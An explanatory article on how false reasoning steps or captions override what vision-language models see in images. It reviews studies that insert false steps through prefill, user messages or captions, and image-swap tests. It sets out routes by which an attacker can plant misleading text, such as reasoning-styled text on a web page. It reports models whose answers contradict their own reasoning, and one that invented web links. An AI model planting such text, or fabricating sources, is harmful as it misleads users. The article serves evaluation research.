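# False reasoning steps that override what an AI model sees

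## How a model combines an image with its own written reasoning

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images or video as input alongside text. A user can, for example, give it a chart and ask a question about it. Many current models write out a series of reasoning steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer, which tends to improve results on hard problems. But these steps become part of the text the model uses to produce its answer, so a false step can lead it to answer wrongly about an image that it reads correctly without that step.

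*Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts* (2026) calls this failure "textual inertia". The model continues from earlier text instead of checking it against the image, and it often follows a false step that someone has inserted into its reasoning. Understanding why this can happen requires knowing how an image enters a language model and what happens to a sentence after the model writes it.

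### From pixels to visual tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers called a vector. An image must also be converted into vectors before the model can use it. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose weights anyone can download. These models have three components. A vision encoder cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector of visual features for each. A much smaller network, the merger, compresses each 2×2 block of neighbouring feature vectors into one visual token, with a vector of the length that the language model expects. The third component is the language model itself. *From Perception to Reasoning*, a survey by Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), describes this three-part design as typical.

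Larger images take up more visual tokens. According to *Vision*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, each visual token covers a block of 28×28 pixels, so an image takes ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉ tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. An image of 1000×1000 pixels takes 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens, about as many as two pages of prose. OpenAI uses slightly larger blocks and counts 1,024 patches for an image of 1024×1024 pixels. When a false sentence of twenty tokens changes a model's answer, the image can therefore contain sixty times as many tokens as the sentence.

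*A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how Qwen2.5-VL, the predecessor of Qwen3-VL, places the vectors for an image in the language model's context like those of any other token. The model draws on image and text through the same operation, called attention. At each position, it computes a weight for every earlier position and mixes in their content in proportion to those weights. The weights in each attention step sum to one, so more weight on the text leaves less for the image. The design doesn't reserve a share for the image or rank visual tokens above written claims about what the image contains.

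### How a written sentence becomes evidence

The model writes one token at a time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, express this as a product of probabilities:

P(Y | text, image) = ∏ P(yᵢ | text, image, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Here Y is everything the model writes and yᵢ is its i-th token. Each new token depends on the supplied text, the image, and all the tokens the model has already produced. The image stays on the right-hand side for every token, so in principle the model can use it at any point. The list of earlier tokens keeps growing, and whatever the model writes about the image becomes input for the tokens that follow.

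Now split Y into a stretch of reasoning r and an answer a. The model first produces r from the text and image, and then produces a from the text, the image and r. If somebody replaces r with a different passage, the second calculation runs exactly as before. The formula has no term for who wrote the reasoning or whether it is true. (A model may still pick up clues from the style of a passage or from the label on it, but it would have to learn to use them.)

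In Zhu and colleagues' simplified formula for chain-of-thought reasoning, the answer depends only on the last reasoning step, and the original input affects the answer only through the steps. If this were literally true, a model could not recover from a wrong last step, whatever the image showed. Real vision-language models could still recover because the visual tokens remain in the context when they generate the answer, but how much they use those tokens is an empirical question.

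### The 2023 experiments on misleading rationales

Zhang and colleagues found early evidence that written reasoning can lower a model's accuracy. They tested models with under a billion parameters on ScienceQA, a set of about 21,000 multiple-choice science questions, many of them with pictures. They first trained a text-only model of about 200 million parameters. It got 81.63% of the questions right when it answered directly, but 69.32% when it wrote a rationale (an explanation of the solution) before answering.

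That drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because accuracy was almost as low, at 69.68%, in a third version where the model gave the answer before the rationale. The rationale could not have misled the model about an answer it had already given, so part of the drop probably came from training the model to produce both in a single output.

In the next experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained two separate models, one to write the rationale and one to answer from the question and the rationale. Without image features, this pair reached 78.57%, still below the score for answering directly. The researchers checked 50 of the errors by hand and found that in 56% of them, the rationale contained a made-up detail that led to the wrong answer. One question showed two magnets and asked whether they would attract or repel each other. The north pole of one faced the south pole of the other, but the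 model wrote in its rationale that south faced south. The rest of its reasoning followed correctly from that mistake. Since like poles repel, it concluded that the magnets would repel, when they would actually attract.

Adding a caption of the picture to the input barely helped, raising accuracy to 79.37%. Adding visual features from an image encoder instead raised it to 85.31% and corrected 60.7% of the hallucination mistakes. That last figure is rough because it comes from a sample of 50 errors, which included 28 hallucination mistakes, 17 of them corrected. Both models received the features, so the answering model may have benefited directly from the picture as well as from better rationales.

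These experiments showed that a mistake in a model's reasoning can carry over into its answer. They did not test what happens when text conflicts with an image, because the model that invented the position of the magnets had never received the picture. It is harder to explain why a model that has the image and can read it still follows the text.

### Thinking variants, roles and prefill

Developers now train models to reason in writing, and they often release both an instruct variant, which answers fairly directly, and a thinking variant, which reasons at length first. Qwen3-VL's developers divided the examples for the first stage of post-training (the training that follows general pretraining) by format. The instruct variant, which they call non-thinking, learned from answers in the standard format, and the thinking variant learned from answers with the reasoning written out. To make sure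 the thinking variant's visual mathematics problems required the picture, they discarded those that another of their models could solve without it. A later stage, in which the smaller models learned from the outputs of stronger ones, used only text, so much of those models' practice in continuing a line of reasoning came from problems with no image to check. An instruct model can also reason step by step if the prompt asks for it, so the two variants differ in degree.

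A model receives a conversation as one long sequence, in which special markers give each part a role. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) distinguishes five roles: system (the developer's standing instructions), user, reasoning, assistant (the answer) and tool (the results of tools the model calls, such as a web search). The markers, which are also tokens, indicate what kind of text follows, but they do not prevent that text from influencing the rest of the sequence.

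Normally, the model generates all of its reasoning and answer itself. With prefill, someone else writes the start of the model's turn, and the model continues from where that text stops. Anthropic recommended prefill for older Claude models as a way to skip preambles or force a reply into a fixed format. Experimenters can also use it to put a false step directly into a model's reasoning and see how the model continues.

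### What counts as an override

Detecting an override requires comparing two of the model's answers to the same question with the correct answer. The model gives one answer from the image and question alone, and the other with the false text added. An override has occurred if the first answer is right and the second is wrong.

In an invented example, a picture shows three cups on a table, and the question is how many cups there are. With only the image and the question, the model gives "three" a probability of 0.92 and "four" a probability of 0.05, and answers three. The experimenter then asks the same question but begins the model's reasoning with a false step: "There are two cups on the left and two on the right, which makes four." The pixels and visual tokens are the same, but the next token now follows a sentence that counts four cups, and in most of the text a language model trains on,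 a count of four cups leads to the answer four. The probabilities become 0.15 for "three" and 0.80 for "four", so the model answers four. This is an override, with a₀ = 3, a₁ = 4 and c = 3.

A false step shows up in this measure only if the answer depends on it. The model might instead have recounted, found three cups and answered correctly, and the inserted step would have had no lasting effect. If the question had been whether there are more than two cups, the model could have accepted the false count completely and still correctly answered yes.

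Researchers need a₀ to distinguish a model that followed the false text from one that could not count the cups in the first place. Without c, any change of answer would look like an override, even a change from one wrong number to another. The natural rate to report is the share of overrides among the questions the model got right at first, which leaves out those it could not answer anyway. Overall accuracy can hide overrides. In another invented example, a model gets 80 of 100 pictures right. False text then makes 20 of those answers wrong, while 5 of the other answers happen to become right. Accuracy falls by 15 points, but the override rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%.

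Most models choose their words with some randomness, so a few right answers would turn wrong on a second run even without any false text. Careful researchers therefore repeat their runs or include a control condition with harmless text of similar length.

### Four routes for false text

Prefill is the most direct route, but it requires control over the exact text that enters the model. Anyone who downloads and runs a model such as Qwen3-VL has that control. A customer who reaches a model through a company's servers has it only if the company allows it, and Anthropic no longer does. Claude 4.6 and later models return an error when a turn is prefilled, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* confirms this for the two newest models. A developer also can't easily insert forged reasoning into the record of an earlier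 turn, because each block of reasoning carries an encrypted signature that lets the company check that Claude wrote it. On recent models, the company also checks that the conversation before the block is unchanged. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, this last check is meant to hinder distillation, the unauthorised training of other models on Claude's reasoning, so protection against false steps looks like a by-product.

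A second route is to place the false text outside the model's own turn, in a user's message, a document or a web page, and word it like reasoning, such as "Let me count the cups. Two on the left…" The text is labeled as user or tool content, but the attacker hopes its style will influence the model more than its label. This takes no special access. A user can do it, and so can a stranger who writes a web page that the model later opens for someone else.

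A hint is a claim about the answer that comes from outside the model's reasoning and isn't presented as part of it, such as a caption that reads "four cups" or a user's remark that there are surely four. Hints can also override the image. Anyone who writes text that accompanies an image can supply a hint, often by accident, for example by leaving an outdated caption on a product photograph.

In the last route, the model writes the false step itself. Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, traced how this happens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model of about 7 billion parameters. They collected multiple-choice questions that the model had answered wrongly after reasoning, cut the reasoning off at several points, and scored the options at each cut, scaling the scores to add up to one. Before any reasoning, the correct option was slightly ahead, with a score of 0.285 against 0.268 for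 the wrong option that the model eventually chose. After the first quarter of the reasoning, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266, and it stayed ahead to the end.

The margins are small, and because the researchers selected only wrong answers, the wrong option was bound to come out on top at some point. By their stricter count, the model had settled on its wrong option by the midpoint of the reasoning in 33.8% of the errors, and later in the rest. Pan and colleagues also replaced the picture with a blank, blurred or unrelated image, left the reasoning unchanged, and measured how much support each option lost. Even in these errors, the real image still favoured the correct option at the end of the reasoning, adding 0.074 to its score, up from 0.036 at the start, and only 0.015 to the score of the wrong option.

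## What happens when false steps are written into the reasoning

When a model writes its own false step, as in the errors that Pan and colleagues traced, it is hard to tell what caused the wrong answer. The step may have misled the model, or the model may have already misread the image and then put the misreading into words. Experimenters can separate these two causes by writing the false step themselves and keeping the image and question the same. They then know which words are false. Two studies from 2026 did this, one with short videos and the other mainly with photographs.

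### One false detail in reasoning about a video

*Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts* starts from STAR, a dataset of about 60,000 questions on 22,000 video clips. The researchers used questions about what a person in the clip could do or what will probably happen next. They removed the multiple-choice options so that a model couldn't answer by elimination. They kept 100 of 590 questions, each with written reasoning that agreed with both its own final answer and the correct one. The clips average about eight seconds.

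The researchers call their procedure the LogicGraph Perturbation Protocol. They first had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, strip the filler from each piece of reasoning and divide the rest into steps. For every step, GPT-4o listed the entities (people and objects), their attributes (such as colour) and the relations between them (such as one object being next to another). It then proposed several false but plausible replacements for one of these items. To choose among them, the researchers used this formula:

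c* = argmax ½ (P_token(c) + P_sentence(c)), over all candidates c

P_token is the average log-probability of the tokens in the replacement, and P_sentence is the average over the whole sentence that contains it. A log-probability is zero when the model gives a token a probability of 1, and it becomes more negative as that probability falls. The formula picks the candidate with the highest mean of P_token and P_sentence.

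In an invented example, a person in a video takes a book from a shelf, and the correct step reads "The person picks up the book and carries it to the desk." Two of the candidates to replace "book" are "towel" and "laptop". The word "towel" scores −0.9 and the sentence containing it scores −1.5, for a mean of −1.2. "Laptop" is slightly less likely as a word, at −1.1, but people carry laptops to desks more often than they carry towels there, so its sentence scores −0.7. Its mean of −0.9 is higher, so the false step will mention a laptop.

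The probabilities come from the model under test, so the protocol selects an error that the model could easily have written. This makes the inserted step realistic but also unusually hard for the model to disregard. Different models may get different false words, which is a reason not to read much into small differences between their results.

Each model received the video, the question and the reasoning up to the end of the altered step, and had to continue from there. The researchers tested five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Three of them (Keye-preview, Keye-1.5 and LongVILA-R1) were trained to reason at length, while InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL reason when prompted to. Every model continued every passage three times.

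### How often the models noticed

The researchers sorted the continuations into four outcomes. In contamination, the model accepts the false detail, for instance by explaining what the person will type on the laptop, or wavers between laptop and book. In passive reflection, it writes about the book without mentioning the laptop. In explicit reflection, it openly rejects the laptop and points to what the video shows. In collapse, it falls into repetitive loops or writes incoherent text.

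The averages below, calculated from the published results for the five models, show how outcomes varied with the type and position of the error.

| Type of error | Altered step | Contamination | Explicit reflection | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | First | 84% | 1.6% | 39% |
| Entity | Second | 88% | 0.6% | 39% |
| Entity | Third | 84% | 3.6% | 56% |
| Relation | First | 79% | 0.4% | 48% |
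| Relation | Second | 72% | 1.4% | 56% |
| Relation | Third | 67% | 2.6% | 71% |
| Attribute | First | 60% | 0.2% | 58% |
| Attribute | Second | 64% | 0.8% | 65% |
| Attribute | Third | 65% | 0.8% | 67% |

Explicit reflection was rare, averaging 1.3% over all models and conditions. The highest rate was 7%, for LongVILA-R1 with entity errors in the third step. Collapse never exceeded 1%. Almost all the remaining cases were passive reflection, which ranged from 7% to 49%.

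The researchers write in their abstract that models successfully correct themselves in under 10% of cases. That figure includes only open corrections, so a model that went back to the book without saying so counts as a failure, even though its user would have received a sound answer.

False entities did the most damage. The researchers suggest that models are especially vulnerable to errors about objects, but the difference may come partly from the questions. If the question is what a person can do next, swapping a book for a laptop changes the possible actions more than swapping a red book for a blue one.

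Training models to reason at length did not clearly protect them. The two Keye models had the highest contamination rates for entity errors in the first step (90% and 92%), compared with 76% for InternVL3 and 79% for Qwen2.5-VL.

### Correct answers after contaminated reasoning

When the false entity was in the first step, Keye-1.5 answered 50 of the 100 questions correctly, but the researchers classed its reasoning as contaminated on 92. Only 8 questions had uncontaminated reasoning, so at least 42 of the correct answers followed contaminated reasoning. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' conclusion that most correct answers came from passive reflection.

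Part of this gap may come from how the researchers counted results. They state that all experiments use pass@3, which normally counts a question as correct if any of three tries succeeds, but also that they settled each final metric by majority vote over the three tries. If accuracy follows the first rule and behaviour the second, a question with one clean, correct try and two contaminated, wrong ones counts as both correct and contaminated.

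For a rough estimate of how much this could matter, suppose that the three tries at each question are independent and that all questions are equally hard. A model that is right on 21% of its tries will then be right at least once on about half the questions, since 1 − 0.79³ ≈ 0.5. If 83% of its tries are contaminated, most of the tries will be contaminated on about 92% of questions. If the 17% of tries that are clean are all correct, only about 4% of tries need to be correct despite contamination to reach 21%. If the model instead does the same thing on all three tries, the full 42% stands. The published figures aren't enough to tell where the true value lies between these two extremes.

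The method of sorting the continuations adds to the uncertainty. The researchers used a text-only language model, Qwen2.5-72B, which received the true detail, the false detail and the text, but not the video. Its instructions count any hesitation between the two details as contamination, and also any mention of the false one in the final answer. A model that wrote "Is it a book or a laptop?", checked, and correctly settled on the book could therefore count as contaminated. Read literally, the rule about final answers would even count "a book, not a laptop" as contamination. Some of the reported contamination is probably the beginning of a correction.

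The effect of position also only partly matches the researchers' report that accuracy and reflection both improve when the error comes later. For entities, accuracy rose from 39% with the error at the first step to 56% at the third, but contamination stayed at 84%. The change was largest for LongVILA-R1, whose accuracy rose from 33% at the second step to 71% at the third, while its contamination rate fell only from 88% to 85%.

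A likely reason is that a model given an error in the third step has already received two correct steps toward the right answer. The researchers agree, and take the result as evidence that the models rely on the earlier correct text and make no better use of the video. Another possibility is that a late error has fewer later steps to affect. The study did not test the same passages with a blank video, which would have shown how much of the accuracy comes from the text alone.

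A smaller experiment tested whether repeating a false word strengthens its influence. In cases where the word appeared exactly twice in the inserted text, the researchers reduced it to one appearance. Contamination tended to fall slightly, and open correction hardly increased. The largest drop was 22 points, for Qwen2.5-VL with entity errors in the second step, which amounts to 6 questions out of 27. For InternVL3 with errors in the first step, contamination rose by 5 points. The subsets contain 11 to 27 questions, too few to establish more than a direction.

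Even the main experiment has only 100 questions per condition, so an accuracy of 50% is uncertain by about ten points either way. More seriously for measuring overrides, the researchers don't report how often each model answered correctly without any false step. They write that accuracy fell for all the models, but nobody can calculate an override rate from their results. What the study does establish is that these models very rarely object aloud to a false detail, even one that the video contradicts. (The researchers also built a remedy that sends the model back to selected video frames.)

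### A false conclusion at the start

In the LogicGraph protocol, the false detail is one part of an otherwise sound argument. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, instead inserted a sentence that states the wrong answer. Their Apple study covers five open models that other groups had made from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct: SpaceR, Video-R1, Vision-R1, VLAA-Thinker and ViGoRL-Spatial. All five had gone through reinforcement learning, which rewarded them mainly for correct final answers. Because they share a starting point, differences between them come largely from this extra training.

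The questions are simple for people. They are about how many objects a picture contains, which of two objects is closer to the camera, or whether one thing is above another. One example is "How many chairs are in the image?", with 1, 2, 5 and 3 as options. The researchers picked a wrong option at random, in this case 5, and built two texts from it.

The Wrong-Think condition starts the model's reasoning with a restatement of the question and the claim that the image shows five chairs, and the model continues from there. Wrong-Caption instead puts the sentence "This is an image with five chairs" before the question in the user's message. Both contain the same false claim, so comparing them shows whether it matters that the claim appears in the model's own reasoning. A third condition, Stop-Think, inserts a short, empty piece of reasoning that announces the final answer and closes, so the model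 answers with almost no reasoning.

Stop-Think, which cuts out the models' reasoning, is a control for the possibility that false steps lower accuracy only by displacing that reasoning. Cutting it out made little difference. On the five main benchmarks, most scores moved by less than 2.5 points, and the two largest changes were gains, of 6.2 points for SpaceR and 5.2 for ViGoRL-Spatial on questions that take several steps. Some losses on three additional benchmarks were larger, including 6.4 points for VLAA-Thinker on one set of real-world scenes. On the simpler questions at least, the models could get most of their answers directly from the image.

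By contrast, accuracy fell substantially with both false reasoning (Wrong-Think) and false captions (Wrong-Caption). On two of the three additional benchmarks, where the questions are harder, Zhao and colleagues report that several models' accuracy nearly collapsed when the false claim was in their reasoning. The models also differed more from one another with false reasoning than with false captions.

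### Drawing a box around the right object

Zhao and colleagues show these accuracy losses only in a plot, but they give exact figures for a separate test. In that test, a model has to locate something from a description, such as a girl in a pink shirt, by giving the coordinates of a box around it. The false text places the object on the opposite side of the image. The test has 9,602 descriptions and no answer options.

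The score is the area where the model's box and the correct box overlap, divided by the total area the two cover. If both boxes are 100×100 pixels and the model's box is 50 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 5,000 pixels and the total area is 15,000, so the score is 0.33. The table shows how much each model's score fell relative to its score without false text, and the share of cases in which the centre of the box moved towards the false side.

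| Model | Loss, false caption | Loss, false reasoning | Moved to false side, caption | Moved to false side, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLAA-Thinker | 6% | 22% | 31% | 40% |
| SpaceR | 39% | 80% | 57% | 45% |
| Vision-R1 | 13% | 11% | 32% | 33% |
| Video-R1 | 52% | 19% | 70% | 40% |

False reasoning harmed VLAA-Thinker and SpaceR much more than a false caption did. The reverse was true for Video-R1, and both harmed Vision-R1 about equally. The effect of placing a claim in the model's own reasoning therefore varies by model, and how a developer trained the model seems to matter at least as much as where the claim appears.

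The last two columns should be read with caution, because the centre of a box that shifted at random would still move towards the false side up to half the time. Only Video-R1 with a caption, at 70%, is far above that. False reasoning cut SpaceR's score by 80%, but its boxes moved in the false direction in only 45% of cases, so much of that loss may come from disrupted output rather than from the model adopting the false location.

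The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, the starting point for all four models, lost 6% with a false caption, and none of the four lost less. Zhao and colleagues didn't test the original model with inserted reasoning because its developers hadn't trained it to write in the required format.

### Three words that change the outcome

In another version of Wrong-Think, the inserted reasoning ends with "but I think", and the model continues from those words. This addition improved accuracy, but rarely to its normal level on the three harder benchmarks. A caption also harmed accuracy less when it was followed by a remark that the writer could be wrong.

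"But" usually signals a contrast, and the phrase "but I think" appears to turn the model against whatever came before it rather than make it check the image again. In a further control, Zhao and colleagues inserted reasoning that contained the correct answer. Accuracy rose well above normal, and adding "but I think" then lowered it. If the phrase had prompted a fresh look at the image, it should have done little harm after a true statement.

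A model could answer many of the questions correctly just by reversing the inserted claim. Some questions, such as whether a lamp is above a table, have only two options. The inserted text claims the wrong one, so a model that reverses it will be right without using the image. On a question with four or five options, reversal eliminates only one. Separate results for questions with two options and questions with more would help show how much of the recovery depends on the image.

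### Misled or unsure

False text could lead to a wrong answer by making the model confident in the false claim, or by leaving it uncertain between two claims so that it guessed. To find out which happened, Zhao and colleagues took the probabilities of the valid answer letters at the first token the model generated and scaled them to add up to one. For example, if the correct letter has a raw probability of 0.03 and the other letters total 0.27, the correct letter scores 0.10. They also calculated entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over several letters and low when one letter has nearly all of it.

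In VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, false reasoning pushed the probability of the correct letter close to zero, while entropy changed only moderately. An undecided model should show high entropy, with probability spread across the letters. In these models, most of the probability had moved to wrong letters, and the researchers describe them as confidently misled. SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial kept more probability on the correct letter. With "but I think", the score of the correct letter recovered strongly and often approached its usual level. Because the measurement comes from the first generated token, it may miss corrections that a model makes later in its reasoning.

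The researchers also added "I'm not sure" to the answer options and told the models to choose it if they were uncertain. On average, the five models chose it on 5.0% of questions without false text and on 4.0% with false reasoning. SpaceR's rate fell from 6.3% to 3.4%. The rates varied a good deal between benchmarks, so the decrease may be noise, but there is no sign that the models recognised the conflict and lacked only a way to report it. With a false caption, the average was slightly higher, at 6.1%.

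For some models, confidence in the correct answer, measured without the false text, predicted whether that answer would survive false reasoning. The researchers scored this as the chance that a model had originally put more probability on the correct letter for a question where it withstood the false reasoning than for one where it gave way. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. SpaceR scored 0.95, Video-R1 0.88 and ViGoRL-Spatial 0.81, but Vision-R1 scored only 0.64 and VLAA-Thinker 0.61, so even a confident reading of the image gave those two little protection. With false captions, all five scores were between 0.64 and 0.73.

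### When the reasoning and the answer disagree

SpaceR resisted the false steps, though its reasoning could still follow them. In one example, the question was where some yellow apples were in a picture, and the inserted reasoning placed them at the top. SpaceR then divided the picture into four boxes, put the apples in the top one and concluded that they were at the top. Its final answer was still "bottom right", which was correct.

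Zhao and colleagues checked how common such mismatches were. They had another language model, Qwen3-32B, compare the last conclusion in the reasoning with the final answer, regardless of whether either was correct. They call agreement between the two "faithfulness", but explain that they mean only consistency, not that the reasoning reports what actually produced the answer. On each of the main benchmarks, two other judge models gave the same verdict as Qwen3-32B in 89% to 94% of cases. Replies that break off before the final answer count as inconsistent, which slightly inflates the number of mismatches.

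When the researchers inserted false reasoning, many of the correct answers contradicted the reasoning before them. The models that best kept their accuracy were also the ones whose answers most often contradicted their reasoning, even when the researchers had inserted nothing. This gives some support to the more surprising interpretation of Keye-1.5's results in the video study, that a model can carry a false detail through its reasoning and still answer correctly. Here each model answered each question once, with almost no randomness, so the pattern can't come from combining several tries.

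Captions produced fewer mismatches, with about 10% to 15% of all replies correct but inconsistent. Most models that answered correctly did so by ignoring the caption and describing the image from scratch. When they answered wrongly, they had usually accepted the caption in their reasoning and based their answer on it.

Models occasionally corrected a false step openly, but they could do so without comparing it with the picture. Given a false statement that a boat was far from some potted plants, Vision-R1 wrote "Wait, no", reconsidered several times and reached the right answer. However, it quoted a description of the image that nobody had supplied and treated the problem as a contradiction between two texts. Other corrections relied on general knowledge, such as the fact that kites usually fly high.

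### Closed models and newer models

Zhao and colleagues also tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025, and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They couldn't prefill these models' reasoning through the companies' services, so they put the false passage in the user's message. They told the model to write visible reasoning between tags, beginning with the passage and not starting a new answer. They report that the models reliably did so.

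This test differs from the one given to the open models. The false passage is labeled as the user's and comes with an instruction to continue it, so a wrong answer may partly reflect the model following that instruction. But these models also carry out reasoning that the user doesn't see before they begin a visible reply, so they could have examined the image before copying out the false passage. The researchers also excluded replies that contained no answer, including refusals.

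With these reservations, the closed models did better than the open ones. Their accuracy fell less under both kinds of false text, their answers agreed with their visible reasoning more often, and a disclaimer often brought their performance close to normal. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate and the most robust on every benchmark, although false text still had some effect on it. The Wrong-Caption results give the fairer comparison between open and closed models because both groups received the caption in the same place.

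A model can read an image correctly and still override what it shows. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this with a picture of four bananas whose caption said there were none. The model counted four in its reasoning and noted the contradiction, but concluded that the caption was probably the premise of a logic puzzle and answered zero. In a similar case with a cat and its reflection, it rejected a caption that mentioned two cats and correctly answered one. It identified the conflict both times but did not resolve it consistently. When false steps were written into its reasoning, it also sometimes made up web links to cropped versions of the picture.

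Open models outside the Qwen2.5-VL family show the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues found losses from false reasoning and false captions in InternVL3-8B and in SenseNova-SI, a model that others trained from it for spatial tasks. There is less evidence on the newer Qwen3-VL models. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean-language benchmark of questions with images from many subjects, includes one example in which the error was the model's own rather than inserted. Given a diagram of logic gates, the instruct variant of Qwen3-VL-32B misread it at first, then corrected itself and identified the top gate as an AND gate. The thinking variant kept to its assumption that it was an OR gate and answered wrongly. The researchers chose this case to illustrate the thinking variant failing where the instruct variant succeeded, and the two had similar accuracy across most types of image, so the example doesn't show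 how often this happens.

*Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) reports systematic evidence from a different kind of test, in which researchers kept a Qwen3-VL model's earlier reasoning but swapped the image. The more of the reasoning they kept, the less accurate the models became.

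## Keeping the reasoning and changing the image

VisualSwap, the test in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, changes the image and keeps the model's reasoning, whereas inserting a false step changes the text and keeps the image. A model first reasons about one image. The researchers then replace that image with a nearly identical one that has a different answer, add a sentence introducing another look at the figure, and let the model continue. The misleading text is now the model's own full line of reasoning, all of which may have been correct for the original image.

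### How the swap works

In one example, the model is asked whether the bar for "Burlywood" is the shortest in a bar chart. In the first chart, that bar reaches about 8 and the one for "Salmon" about 5, so the model answers no. In the second chart, Burlywood is the shortest, but after the words "Wait, let me check the figure again", the model repeats the old lengths and answers no again. In another example, the first graph shows the parabola x² and the second shows the V-shaped |2x − 3| + 1. This time the model writes that it had misidentified the function, works out the slopes again and corrects its answer.

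The researchers build a new input from the second image, the question, the old reasoning and the announcement, and the model processes all of it from the beginning, so the image doesn't change mid-run. The model no longer has the first image and can't compare the two. It can only detect that the old reasoning doesn't fit the second image. VisualSwap is therefore a form of inserted reasoning in which the inserted text is what the model wrote about the first image.

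The test set, VS-Bench, has 800 pairs of images, 200 from each of four existing benchmarks. MathVista supplies charts and function plots, MathVerse geometry problems, MathVision competition mathematics, and MMMU-Pro expert-level questions from many professions. The second image in each pair is the benchmark's original. Annotators made the first by changing a decisive detail with Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator. Both images have the same resolution, so they use the same number of visual tokens. Five volunteers received 50 pairs each and found the decisive difference every time, though they could compare the two images.

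The researchers measure the effect as a drop in accuracy:

Δ = Acc_base − Acc_probe

Acc_base is the percentage of questions a model gets right from the second image and the question alone, and Acc_probe is the percentage it gets right after the swap.

### Results for 15 models

All 15 models lost accuracy. The table pairs each instruct variant with its thinking variant. (A name such as 235B-A22B means that the model has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion of them for each token.)

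| Model | Instruct: alone → after swap | Drop | Thinking: alone → after swap | Drop | Ratio of drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1% → 46.6% | 22.5 | 76.0% → 36.6% | 39.4 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6% → 61.8% | 17.9 | 84.9% → 36.6% | 48.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 70.5% → 49.6% | 20.9 | 81.1% → 26.6% | 54.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 81.1% → 61.3% | 19.9 | 88.8% → 34.1% | 54.6 | 2.7 |
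| ERNIE-4.5-VL-28B-A3B | 63.3% → 29.0% | 34.3 | 79.9% → 19.6% | 60.3 | 1.8 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 48.4% → 21.4% | 27.0 | 69.8% → 27.4% | 42.4 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B and OpenVLThinker | 48.6% → 29.4% | 19.3 | 50.4% → 28.6% | 21.8 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B and VL-Rethinker | 48.6% → 29.4% | 19.3 | 56.8% → 27.5% | 29.3 | 1.5 |

The researchers describe thinking variants as nearly three times as vulnerable as instruct variants. That holds for the three larger Qwen3-VL models, but across the six pairs at the top of the table, thinking variants drop by an average of 49.9 points and instruct variants by 23.8, a ratio of about two. The gap is smallest in the Qwen2.5 family, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two models that other groups trained from it, OpenVLThinker and VL-Rethinker, all end up between 27% and 30% after the image swap.

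A model that scores higher on the image alone can lose more points after the swap. Kimi-VL's thinking variant drops much more than its instruct variant but is still more accurate after the swap. From 8B to 235B, the drop for the Qwen3-VL thinking variants grows from 39.4 to 54.6 points, but their accuracy after the swap barely changes (36.6% and 34.1%). Most of the growth comes from the larger model's better score on the image alone. Among the instruct variants, the largest model is 15 points more accurate after the swap than the smallest. The researchers' statement that scale doesn't help therefore fits the thinking variants better than the instruct ones.

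Δ compares two overall accuracies, so it isn't an override rate. *Recompute or Reuse?* (Fan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring one. It tested 16 models on the same 800 pairs, but counted only the pairs where a model had answered correctly on each image alone. After the swap, the instruct version of Qwen3-VL-8B gave the right answer for the new image in 49.5% of these cases, and the thinking version did so in 15.8%. At 32B, the figures were 59.0% and 31.8%. The override rates for these four models are therefore between 41% and 84%. They may be somewhat too high, because the researchers cut replies off at 256 tokens, and more than a fifth of the replies matched neither the old answer nor the new one.

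### Whether the second image is harder

If the second images were harder, accuracy would fall even if the old reasoning had no influence. To rule this out, the VisualSwap researchers tested every model on each image separately. The average scores differed by at most 6.3 points, too little to explain drops of 18 to 60 points.

The published tables are inconsistent, however, about which image the base accuracy was measured on. The researchers define it as accuracy on the second image, but the table that compares the two images lists the same figures under the first. If that table is right, the drop for the 235B thinking model is about 50 points rather than 54.6.

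The comparison table probably has its first-image and second-image columns reversed. Counts elsewhere in the paper show that this model answered 675 of the 800 first images correctly, or 84.4%, but the table lists 84.4% under the second image. The three other models in that analysis have the same mismatch. If the columns are reversed, the published drops are correct.

### How much of the old reasoning it takes

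The researchers repeated the swap but kept only the first part of the old reasoning. With none of it, the 235B thinking model scored 88.8%. Averaged over the four benchmarks, its accuracy was 67.5% with the first quarter, 40.8% with three quarters and 34.1% with all of it. The instruct variant's accuracy fell more slowly, from 81.1% with none of the reasoning to 76.5%, 64.1% and 61.3% with those same amounts.

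The first quarter of the reasoning alone lowered the thinking model's score by 21 points. The last quarter, which normally includes the conclusion, lowered it by only 7 more. This suggests the model is misled mainly by what it wrote about the image while reasoning, and less by the answer it had already given.

Fan and colleagues tested this directly by deleting parts of the old reasoning. With the reasoning intact, 16 models averaged 14.3% correct answers. Removing the sentences that contained observations, quantities or deductions raised the average to 59.5%, while removing other sentences of similar total length raised it only to 15.8%. Deleting only the stated final answer barely changed which of the two answers the models preferred.

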